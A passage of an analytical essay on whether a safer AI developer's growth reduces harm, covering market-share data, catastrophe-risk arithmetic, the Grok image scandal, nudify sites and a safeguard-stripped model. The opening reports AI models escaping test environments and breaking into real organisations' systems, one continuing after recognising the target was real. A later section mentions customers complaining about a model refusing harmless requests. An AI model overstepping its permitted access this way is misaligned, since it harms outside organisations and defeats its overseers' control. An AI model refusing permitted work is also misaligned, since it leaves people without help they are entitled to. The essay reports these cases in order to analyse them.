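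A few days earlier, Anthropic had also disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April. It found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. In the worst incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database of live data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. In another, Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The third model, an internal one, stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may show that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

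Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas AISI's rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five. These rates are too far apart for either to be a fixed property of Anthropic's models. AISI's figures come from a single exercise in which it deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic searched its records for every run in which a model could have got online.

OpenAI's record that month was no better. Its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident prompted Anthropic's review. In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testers, including AISI, had found new cases involving both companies' models.

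These incidents provide little evidence about harm per use among customers, because AISI and Anthropic had both switched off filters that normally come with the models. Anthropic claims that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the incidents are good evidence that a developer can harm outsiders without selling anything. The three organisations would have been no safer if Anthropic had had more or fewer customers.

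### Harm that grows with use

The effect of market share on total harm depends on how the harms from different developers combine. In the simplest case, each use adds harm separately, as with bad medical advice. Suppose an unsafe chatbot gives seriously harmful advice once in 100,000 conversations and a responsible one once in 500,000. If 100 million conversations move from the first to the second, the number of harmful answers in those conversations falls from 1,000 to 200. Each conversation that moves reduces the expected harm slightly, even if the unsafe chatbot keeps most of its other users.

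Harm from dependence probably adds up in a similar way for one person, but across many people it may grow faster than use. A student who relies on a chatbot can still learn from classmates who don't. If the whole class relies on it, nobody is left to notice its mistakes. The harm of each additional use would then depend on how many other people use AI, so a responsible developer that brings in many new users may do more harm than one would estimate from its product's harm per use alone. Moving existing users to the responsible product would still reduce harm if that product encouraged less dependence.

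### Misuse, where one willing supplier may be enough

A person who wants help with a crime needs only one product that will give it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of each of four leading models. The cost was more than a hundred times higher for the strongest safeguards than for the weakest. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who is refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest models within reach.

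Market share may still matter a little, because some people give up after a refusal. Suppose every would-be fraudster first tries the chatbot he already has. The responsible product always refuses, and a tenth of the people it refuses give up while the rest go to an unsafe product, which always helps. If the responsible developer's share of these people rises from 20% to 60%, the proportion who get help falls only from 98% to 94%. If half of those refused give up, it falls from 90% to 70%. The responsible developer's growth may therefore prevent a good deal of casual misuse, but it does almost nothing to stop people planning something serious, who are probably the least likely to give up.

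Taking customers from an unsafe competitor reduces harm less when its models are open-weight, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer loses every customer. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have all released the parameters of their most advanced models without protection against tampering. Better safeguards on a model that is already hard to misuse won't stop people from misusing the downloaded ones. They would have to lose access to poorly safeguarded models or find them much less capable than they need.

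### A catastrophe that any developer could cause

Suppose that the danger comes from building and testing very capable systems, as it did on a small scale in July 2026, and that a failure at any one company could be catastrophic for everyone. In a hypothetical example with five developers, each has a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.99⁵, or 95.10%, so the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 4.90%.

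A responsible developer with a risk of only 0.2% then enters. Six companies now have to avoid catastrophe, and the chance that they all do is:

0.99⁵ × 0.998 = 94.91%

The total risk rises to 5.09%, even though the newcomer is five times safer than each of the others. If one of the original five had become that safe instead, the total would have fallen to 4.13%.

This calculation doesn't depend on market share. The newcomer could have 1% of the customers or 90%, and the total risk would still be 5.09% unless its presence changed what the others did. To bring the total back to what it was before the newcomer entered, each of the five rivals would have to lower its risk from 1% to about 0.96%, or one of them would have to lower its own to 0.8%. These reductions are small, so a developer's influence on its rivals could matter more than its sales. That influence can also be harmful. If the rivals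 hurry because of the new competitor and their risks rise to 1.1% each, the total becomes 5.57%.

Entry would also help if it drove one of the five away from the most advanced work. The total would then be 4.13%, since four developers at 1% and one at 0.2% would remain. Winning customers might help do this by leaving a rival short of money. But this works only if the rival stops building dangerous systems, and a company with patient investors or government backing can lose many customers without stopping.

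The calculation assumes that the danger comes from developing a model. If the danger came from copies running in customers' businesses, each additional copy might add to the risk, making this another harm that grows with use.

### Whether the risks are independent

Real developers use similar methods and often the same outside testers, so their risks are unlikely to be fully independent. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a summary of a talk, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks on one AI agent also worked on different models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers tried to take over agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model. These are ordinary security failures, and a catastrophe might have different causes, but they show that developers share weaknesses.

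A shared weakness lowers the chance that at least one developer fails, because the failures tend to coincide. The table compares independent risks with two cases of shared risk. In the middle row, half of each developer's risk comes from a single event that affects them all. In the last row, all of the risk comes from such an event, so anything that makes the safer developer fail also makes the others fail.

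| | Five developers at 1% | A sixth enters at 0.2% | One of the five drops to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 4.90% | 5.09% | 4.13% |
| Half of each risk shared | 2.98% | 3.07% | 2.58% |
| All risk shared | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Entry does not lower the total in any row, no matter how the risks are related, because adding another way for something to go wrong can't make it less likely that something does. Making one developer safer also helps less when developers share a weakness, since the other four still have it. If they share all of their risk, making one safer does not lower the total.

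All of this treats one catastrophe as being as bad as several, which is right for human extinction. For a disaster that could happen more than once, a better measure is the expected number of disasters, which is the sum of the individual risks whether or not they are independent. That gives 0.050 disasters with five developers, 0.052 after the sixth enters and 0.042 if one of the five becomes safer.

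Developers' risks can also be linked because developers react to one another. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some cited competitors' conduct. Lax conduct at one company may therefore raise the risk at the others. A visible accident can instead lower it. Anthropic reviewed its 141,006 runs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and other developers could learn from both cases. Such warnings reduce total harm only if the first serious failure is small enough to learn from.

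A responsible developer's growth therefore does most to reduce everyday harms, such as bad advice, and only to the extent that it replaces unsafe use. It reduces casual misuse somewhat, but hardly affects determined misuse while a capable unsafe model is within reach. Catastrophic risk from AI development doesn't depend directly on market share. A developer that wants to grow mainly because it fears catastrophe has to show that its growth makes its rivals safer or leads one of them to stop competing. It can't show either by counting the customers it has won from them.

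## Whether buyers switch between AI products because of safety

Economists have begun to study how readily buyers switch between AI products by looking at how use of existing models changes when a new one is released. If buyers regard the new model as a substitute for an existing one, use of the existing one should fall.

### What new releases do to rival models

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for falls in the use of rival models after a new release on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of language models through a single connection. Changing models there takes little effort, so if buyers switch readily anywhere, they should do so there. Fradkin collected data on the daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and examined three releases. When Anthropic released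 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly after their releases, again with no obvious fall in the use of competing models. Fradkin takes this as a sign that the two Gemini models expanded the market.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the rest of the year and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost exactly as much use as its successor gained. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of use on OpenRouter within a week, partly because it was free in a popular coding app, yet use of its leading rivals continued on earlier trends. On Azure, the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-4o did cause a steep drop in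 the share of firms using the two most popular existing models. But nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so this was probably another case of a company replacing its own product.

Neither paper quantifies the diversion ratio. Taken at face value, the charts suggest that diversion between rival developers is close to zero in the first few weeks, well below the 20% break-even in the earlier examples. If so, a responsible developer's new model would mainly replace that developer's old one. This would reduce harm if the new model had better safeguards, but the developer wouldn't need to win any customers to do it.

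The true ratio is probably higher than it appears from the charts, because OpenRouter was growing so fast. Daily use rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion in the three months that Fradkin studied, which at a steady rate means 43% growth every 20 days. If a release kept a rival model's use level for 20 days when it would otherwise have grown at that rate, its use would end up 30% lower than without the release, but the chart would show no fall. Something like this may have happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Demirer and colleagues saw use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flatten as Gemini grew, though without a clear break on the release date.

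OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that it handles just under 1% of paid language model use, and programming and role-play are heavily over-represented there.

A survey of ordinary users suggests more switching. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Fourteen said they would move to a competitor, ten said they would stop using AI, and the rest said they would keep their plan or take a cheaper one. So 58% of those who would leave ChatGPT would go to a competitor. Because that figure is based on only 24 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. The question was also about leaving ChatGPT, whereas the break-even depends on what a responsible developer's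 new customers would otherwise have used.

Many people and firms use several products at once, which makes displacement harder to detect. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps each drew on a mix of models. Demirer and colleagues found that by mid-2025 about half of the firms on Azure used more than one model in a given month, but for most of those, a single model accounted for over 90% of use. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic by the OECD's AI team, reports that consumers who use smaller chatbots almost always use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as well. Someone who uses an unsafe chatbot from a small company therefore probably already uses a mainstream one, and adding another mainstream chatbot would not necessarily reduce their use of the unsafe one.

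### The boycott of ChatGPT

Product launches show how buyers respond to quality and price, but in late February 2026 many people switched chatbots because of AI companies' dealings with the US Department of War. Anthropic declined a partnership with the department and OpenAI accepted one. Users then began boycotting ChatGPT over what *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes as a $200 million contract.

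*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% on 28 February, doubling in two days. ChatGPT uninstalls nearly quadrupled on 28 February. These figures are rough. Another analytics company put the rise in Claude's downloads on 28 February at 88%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

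The percentages are large partly because Claude was small. ChatGPT had 60 times its mobile audience, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Lee reports that ChatGPT's daily app users in the US were only 2% below the previous week's level on 1 March, although visits to its website were down 17%. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3% the next day. Claude had also been climbing the US App Store rankings before the boycott, from 124th on 28 January to roughly the top 30 by 22 February.

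The organisers' count is a poor guide to how many people left ChatGPT. In early March, they claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which included sharing a boycott message or registering on the campaign's website. They later claimed 2.5 million, and neither figure was verified. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have been about 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February (OODA Loop, *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*).

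Some of the change seems to have lasted. Huang (2026) finds in *State of AI 2026*, also from Sensor Tower, that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but that the gap afterwards stayed much narrower than before. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed American adults with the polling company Ipsos and found that 3.0% had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. There was no survey from before the boycott for comparison, and each survey used a new sample with only 50 to 90 Claude users. Epoch AI warns that its data can't link the rise to any event.

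The boycotters objected to military and surveillance uses of OpenAI's technology; ChatGPT's answers had not become more dangerous that week. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump. The boycott is still some evidence that buyers consider harm to others, since few of those who left can have expected the contract to harm them. But the contract was a public decision that anybody could understand, and a difference between refusing 86% and 93% of harmful requests is unlikely to cause a similar boycott.

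Many users also protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the less cautious models in Anthropic's 2025 tests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces the protest to people's reliance on the model for work and their emotional attachment to it. Being forced to switch made them angrier. Such reliance and attachment may keep people using an unsafe product even after a better one appears.

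### Larger shifts in market share

The boycott was small beside other changes in the consumer market. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports estimates by the analytics company Similarweb of each chatbot's share of visits. Total visits to AI websites were also rising, by 70% over the year according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. The last column combines the two, assuming that the total grew by 70% between the dates of the two shares:

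| | Share a year earlier | Share in 2026 | Implied change in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 53.7% | up 18% |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 26.7% | about six times as many |
| Claude | 1.4% | nearly 8% | over nine times as many |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4% | up 13% |
| Grok | about 3% | about 3% | up 70% |

ChatGPT lost 24 points of market share but probably gained visits. DeepSeek and Grok, whose makers both got an F from the Future of Life Institute, also lost share while probably gaining visits. DeepSeek's drop in share therefore doesn't show that its users were leaving for Claude or Gemini, though its use might have grown more without those competitors.

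Many of the new visits came from new users. The OECD analysis estimates that, on average across 37 countries, the share of people using one of the three main chatbots rose from 18% to 28% in the year to January 2026. That increase accounts for more than a third of the users at the end of the year.

Gemini's rise was the biggest shift in the consumer market, but safety does not explain it. Huang attributes it to Google's distribution, including Gemini's presence on Android phones. Google also did worse than OpenAI, the market leader, on all three sets of safety tests in the Future of Life Institute's index.

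Claude's gains are harder to explain, but most of them can't be due to the boycott. PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* reports that Claude's share of web traffic rose from 6.0% to 8.9% in the month to 26 May, almost three months after the boycott began. Huang describes Claude's new users as largely professionals, and the OECD analysis finds that they visit coding and workplace sites more than ChatGPT or Gemini users do. This is consistent with people choosing Claude because it is good at their work.

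### What businesses pay for

The best neutral figures on business customers come from Ramp, an American company that handles other firms' expenses and can see which AI suppliers they pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put Anthropic's figure at 43.8% by August.

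A diversion ratio calculated from such figures depends on the period chosen. In January, Anthropic gained 2.8 percentage points and OpenAI lost 0.9, which would give a ratio of 32% if every firm that OpenAI lost had gone to Anthropic. In April, Anthropic gained 3.8 points and OpenAI lost 2.9, which would give 76% on the same assumption. Over the year to April, Anthropic's figure quadrupled while OpenAI's barely changed, which would give about zero. None of these figures measures the true ratio, because OpenAI might have grown a good deal over the year without Anthropic's competition.

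Some firms add a supplier instead of switching. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of Ramp's customers paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 8% a year earlier. He suggests that either different teams prefer different models or firms are trying out Anthropic before settling on one supplier. If the second explanation is right, more displacement may follow. That displacement might easily not show up in Ramp's figures. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that they count the firms that pay a supplier and ignore how much each one spends.

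*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of business teams changed supplier in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the supplier they already had. Its market-share figures match those of a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they warrant more caution than Ramp's payment records. The low switching rate, though, is consistent with what Demirer and colleagues saw when new Claude models came out.

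Commentators hardly mention safety when they explain Anthropic's lead or what might end it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* lists rising costs, limited computing capacity and per-token pricing as the main threats. In its August figures, Ramp adds the growing use of cheaper models. Customers who choose a developer because its models code well also get its safeguards, but they have a reason to leave if a less careful rival's models become better at coding.

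Even a clear shift from OpenAI to Anthropic would not show that unsafe use had fallen, because the tests in the previous section do not establish which of the two causes less harm per use. Harm might fall more when a firm stops using a badly safeguarded model from a smaller company, but figures for the two market leaders don't show how often that happens.

### Why safety is hard to buy

A programmer can often tell within an hour whether a model writes good code, but judging its safety takes far longer because serious failures are rare. In the earlier example, the unsafe chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the responsible one does so in one of every 500,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day therefore has a 3.6% chance of getting such advice in a year from the unsafe chatbot and a 0.7% chance from the responsible one. More than 96% of people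 who use the unsafe chatbot this much would see nothing wrong all year, and some of the others wouldn't recognise the advice as bad.

Most buyers can't practically test a model themselves either. To be 95% confident that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, a buyer would need about 300,000 test conversations with no failures, and someone would have to check every answer. A large business learns more from ordinary use. Over a million conversations, it could expect ten failures from the unsafe chatbot and two from the responsible one, but it would only know about them if someone noticed and recorded them. Other buyers have to rely on published tests, whose results differ on which company is safest.

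Knowing which product is safer would solve only part of the problem, since much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the responsible chatbot prevents $2 of harm per user each month, and only 20 cents of that harm would have fallen on the user. A customer who thinks only of herself will pay at most 20 cents more a month for it. If the safeguards cost the developer 50 cents per user each month, she won't cover the cost, even though they prevent $2 of harm. Some customers will pay to protect other people, as the boycott suggests, but a developer that relies on them may stay small.

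The studies of demand can't show how much buyers would pay for safety, because models that differ in safety also differ in ability, price and speed. An experiment could offer randomly chosen customers the same model with stronger or weaker safeguards at different prices. It would need to charge them real money, because people may say they value safety but be unwilling to pay for it. It would also have to vary protection for the customer separately from protection for everyone else. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether customers were paying for their own privacy or to protect other people from fraud.

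### Reliability and security

Businesses seem to pay for something beyond measured ability. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept most of the use on OpenRouter throughout 2025. The benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or buyers may worry about privacy, poor support or an unfamiliar brand. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report on OpenRouter's data, argues that users will pay more for a model that is much better or that they trust more. Neither study separates trust from quality, so the price gap does not measure what customers will pay for security.

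If some customers choose closed models because they seem more secure, the public may benefit, since the safeguards on closed models are harder to remove. But ordinary customers would not have removed the safeguards anyway, and anyone who wants to remove them can still download an open-weight model.

Security and public safety overlap most when the buyer would be among the victims of an attack. A firm whose AI agent handles customer records will pay to stop attackers from taking control of it, which also protects those customers. The firm also has some reason to avoid an agent that might break into a stranger's systems while doing its work, because the stranger could sue. Filters that stop the AI supplier's other customers from committing fraud don't benefit the firm, and if they sometimes block its own legitimate requests, it may prefer a supplier without them.

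The best supplier for a firm's own security may therefore not be the best for other people. A business that cared most about security might well choose Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the hardest model to hijack in Gray Swan's tests. However, an earlier Google model was worse than most of its rivals at refusing harmful requests.

Buyers' desire for privacy sometimes conflicts with preventing misuse. To catch customers who misuse a model, a developer has to look at what they do with it, which usually means keeping records for a while. A business with trade secrets may prefer a supplier that keeps none. OpenRouter lists suppliers' data-retention policies next to their prices and speeds, so customers there can easily choose on that basis. A developer that promises to keep no records becomes more attractive to honest businesses but will find it harder to notice fraudsters.

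## Demand for unsafe products that no safe product satisfies

An honest business may use a chatbot despite its weak safeguards because it is cheap or works well, while a fraudster may choose the same chatbot because its safeguards are weak. If the developer strengthened the safeguards without changing the price or quality, the business would keep using the chatbot, but the fraudster would leave.

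A responsible developer can win the business with a better or cheaper product, but it can't win the fraudster at any price, because he wants what its safeguards forbid. In the two-firm model, *g* would be close to zero for him, even if it were high for everybody else.

The same person can want some things that a safe product provides and others that no safe product will. A schoolboy may do his homework with a responsible developer's chatbot and use another app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. He is the developer's customer, but his use of its chatbot does not reduce the harm he causes with the other app.

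### When a few users cause most of the harm

Suppose that 100 people use an unsafe product, once each. Ninety-five of them merely tolerate its weak safeguards and cause 1 unit of harm each. The other five want help with something harmful and cause 50 units each. A responsible developer, whose product causes 0.2 units per use, then wins 76 of the 95:

| | Tolerant users left | Harmful users left | Responsible users | Total harm |
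|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 5 | 0 | 345 |
| Responsible developer wins 76 | 19 | 5 | 76 | 284 |
| Responsible developer wins all 95 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 269 |
| No switching, but two harmful users are stopped | 95 | 3 | 0 | 245 |

In the second row, the responsible developer has 76% of the users, but harm has fallen by only 18%. Even if it won every user it could, harm would fall by 22%, which is less than the reduction from stopping two of the five harmful users.

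Using the unsafe product's average harm per use would hide this. At the average of 3.45 units, 76 switches would prevent about 247 units of harm, but they prevent only 61. The average also gives a break-even diversion ratio of 6%, when the ratio is 20% for the users the responsible developer can win. The formula should therefore use the harm per use of the buyers who switch, which may be far below the average for the product they leave.

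The result depends on how concentrated the harm is. If the five harmful users caused 5 units each instead of 50, the same 76 switches would cut total harm by about half.

Winning tolerant users could still affect the harmful ones indirectly, because the unsafe seller loses 76% of its customers. Suppose it can no longer cover its costs and closes, and the remaining tolerant users move to the responsible product. Total harm falls to 19 if the five harmful users then give up, but is 269 if they find another equally unsafe seller. This indirect effect is potentially much larger than the direct one, but it occurs only if the seller depends on tolerant customers and the harmful product becomes unavailable when the seller closes.

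### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), has a public account on Musk's social network, X. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

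Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| Source | What it examined | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, classified by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days (41% of the total) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children (65%) |
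| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Images the account posted over 24 hours | About 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

Oh's figure comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Over nine days, her hourly rate would give 1.4 million images, fairly close to the *Times* estimate. The AI Forensics figure appears in Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate got a higher total partly because it included men and children and counted swimwear as sexual. It also estimated, based on 101 images in its sample, that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone could put the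 true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

These estimates do not measure how many of the people depicted had consented, and they exclude anything users made privately in Grok's own app. They are still good evidence of scale, because different methods all gave totals well over a million sexualised images in little more than a week.

Tools for making such pictures already existed, so most of these users could have made them earlier, but many had probably never looked for a tool. They tried it when a social network they already used let them make a picture by typing a single sentence. Demand for what safeguards forbid therefore varies in strength, and some of it appears only when the product is easy to reach. A mainstream company's safeguards can prevent a lot of the harm from casual users, even if they never stop a determined one.

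But a competitor's market share would not have prevented it. Grok had only about 3% of visits to AI chatbot websites in the estimates given earlier, which probably miss most of its use inside X. Someone who did all their work with a chatbot with strong safeguards could still open X and ask Grok for a picture.

On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, which Conger and colleagues say significantly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that nobody could ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok still sometimes made sexualised images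 of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

Regulators in several countries opened investigations, but these have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X in January and had not decided by October whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app, because British law did not fully cover chatbots. The company nevertheless blocked images of real people in revealing clothing in the app after Ofcom contacted it, and later blocked pornographic images for UK users. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service without mentioning Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting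 that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Apps that undress photographs

A better chatbot could attract some of Grok's users, because Grok has many ordinary uses, but it could attract hardly any users of an app sold for undressing people in photographs.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online harms, found 181 websites that could turn a picture of a real person into a nude one. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their traffic at more than 40 million unique visitors a month, including 9 million to the largest site. Most give away a few images and then charge as little as $1 per image. Someone who visits several sites may be counted more than once, and the list includes general image editors and face-swapping tools that lack safeguards, so some visitors probably wanted something harmless. The total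 may also miss some demand, because ISD counted only sites that a normal web search could find.

If well-guarded AI were a substitute for these sites, its rapid growth should have reduced their traffic, or at least slowed its growth. The available figures show no fall. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that visits to ten leading sites rose 4% in six months, to more than 10 million in October 2025. A year later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported over 38 million visits in October to the ten most popular sites, based on an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The two lists may contain different sites, so the figures don't show that traffic almost quadrupled. They also don't show what traffic would have been without the growth of well-guarded chatbots, but they give no reason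 to think that people were leaving undressing sites for Claude or Gemini.

What users want from the sites explains why. ISD studied requests for these images and the discussions around them, and found that people wanted power over a particular woman, or to humiliate her in public, as well as sexual gratification. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 such images and videos on 4chan. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the people targeted, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, which suggests that users increasingly choose people they know. A picture of an invented woman would not satisfy a user who wants to hurt a classmate.

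The 4chan data also support the idea that a few people cause much of the harm. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of active producers sustained the community, and that the most prolific made 780 items, or 3% of the total. These producers also taught others how to make the images, so stopping one might prevent more harm than that person's own output causes.

### A model sold for not refusing

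Abliteration is a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells language models for tasks other models decline. At the end of August 2026 it released a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the safeguards removed. The Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, earlier that month. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration advertises its version for offensive hacking, security testing and work with AI agents. The model cannot make images, and Abliteration told Wright that the model won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Abliteration claims that it is otherwise as capable as GLM-5.3.

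Even if all of Z.ai's customers had moved to a responsible developer the day after GLM-5.3 came out, Abliteration could still have built its product. An earlier Z.ai model had ranked first on one of the refusal tests described above.

Abliteration's likely customers are more mixed than those of an undressing site. Wright thinks the company is aiming at developers annoyed by mainstream models, especially Anthropic's. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. A security engineer whose harmless requests are refused would probably accept a model with safeguards if they didn't get in the way of her work, but a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers would not.

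How much harm the product causes depends on the proportions of these two groups, and Wright's article has no figures for either. Download counts for similar models would help little, because a model downloaded once may be used a million times or never. Copies that people run on their own computers need not send usage records to the developer. A survey would also be hard to trust, since the users who matter most have the strongest reasons to lie.

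### When a partial substitute can exist

A responsible developer can compete for some of this demand if it can supply what buyers want without what makes it harmful. With hacking tools, the same answer may protect a network or help someone attack it, depending on who asks. A developer can therefore check customers' identities and employers, give approved security researchers a less restricted model, and monitor how they use it. Anthropic imposed this kind of restriction when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

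Suppose a developer approves 1,000 researchers in this way, of whom 400 would otherwise have used an unguarded model and 600 would have used nothing comparable. An honest researcher accidentally causes 0.1 units of harm with the unguarded model and 0.02 with the monitored one. The new service adds 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 units of harm and prevents 400 × 0.1 = 40, so total harm falls by 20 units. The diversion ratio is 40%, twice the 20% needed to break even.

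The gain is small because honest researchers were already causing little harm. If one impostor gets through the vetting and causes 50 units of harm that he couldn't have caused otherwise, total harm rises by 30. A fair assessment would also count the attacks prevented when researchers find and fix weaknesses, which could easily outweigh everything in this calculation. Vetted access may also draw paying customers away from companies such as Abliteration. That might make unguarded models less profitable to sell, although criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

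Sexual content is harder to separate. A developer could offer adult material behind age checks, and there is some evidence that regulators can get sellers to introduce them. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and the site introduced them. But of the 163 undressing sites that ISD could reach from the UK, only two verified that visitors were adults.

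An age check shows that the customer is an adult, but it doesn't show that the woman in the photograph consented. A responsible version of the product would have to generate invented people or require proof of consent from real ones, so it would appeal only to customers who didn't care whom the picture showed.

Suppose such a service attracts 1,000 users and causes 0.2 units of harm per user, or 200 in all. A hundred of them switch from undressing apps, whose users cause 10 units each on average. If the hundred were typical, their switching would prevent 1,000 units of harm and the service would clearly be worthwhile. If they were the least harmful users, causing 1 unit each, their switching would prevent only 100 units and total harm would rise. The service would need them to have been causing at least 2 units each, on average, to break even. The motives ISD found suggest that the users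 most willing to switch would often be the less harmful ones, so a developer should not assume that those who switch were causing the average amount of harm.

E-cigarettes are a useful comparison because researchers have measured both the smokers who switch to them and the young people who start vaping. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) assigned 886 people who wanted to stop smoking to either e-cigarettes or nicotine-replacement therapy. A year later, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. Most of those who stopped in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, so for them e-cigarettes had replaced cigarettes. The US National Youth Tobacco Survey found that 11.7% of high-school students had recently vaped in 2017, rising to 27.5% in 2019. Only 7.6% had smoked cigarettes in 2017, so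 most of the new vapers can't have been switching from them. By 2024, the share who vaped had fallen to 7.8%.

Whether the harm to new users outweighs the benefit to smokers who switch depends mainly on how harmful vaping is. In 2015, Public Health England estimated that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking, which critics have disputed. If the estimate is right, one smoker who switches completely offsets the harm to 19 people who start vaping and would otherwise have used neither product. If one in 20 of those new users went on to smoke because of vaping, the number would drop to about ten. A partial substitute can therefore reduce harm even if most of its users are new, provided that it is much safer and people who switch do so completely.

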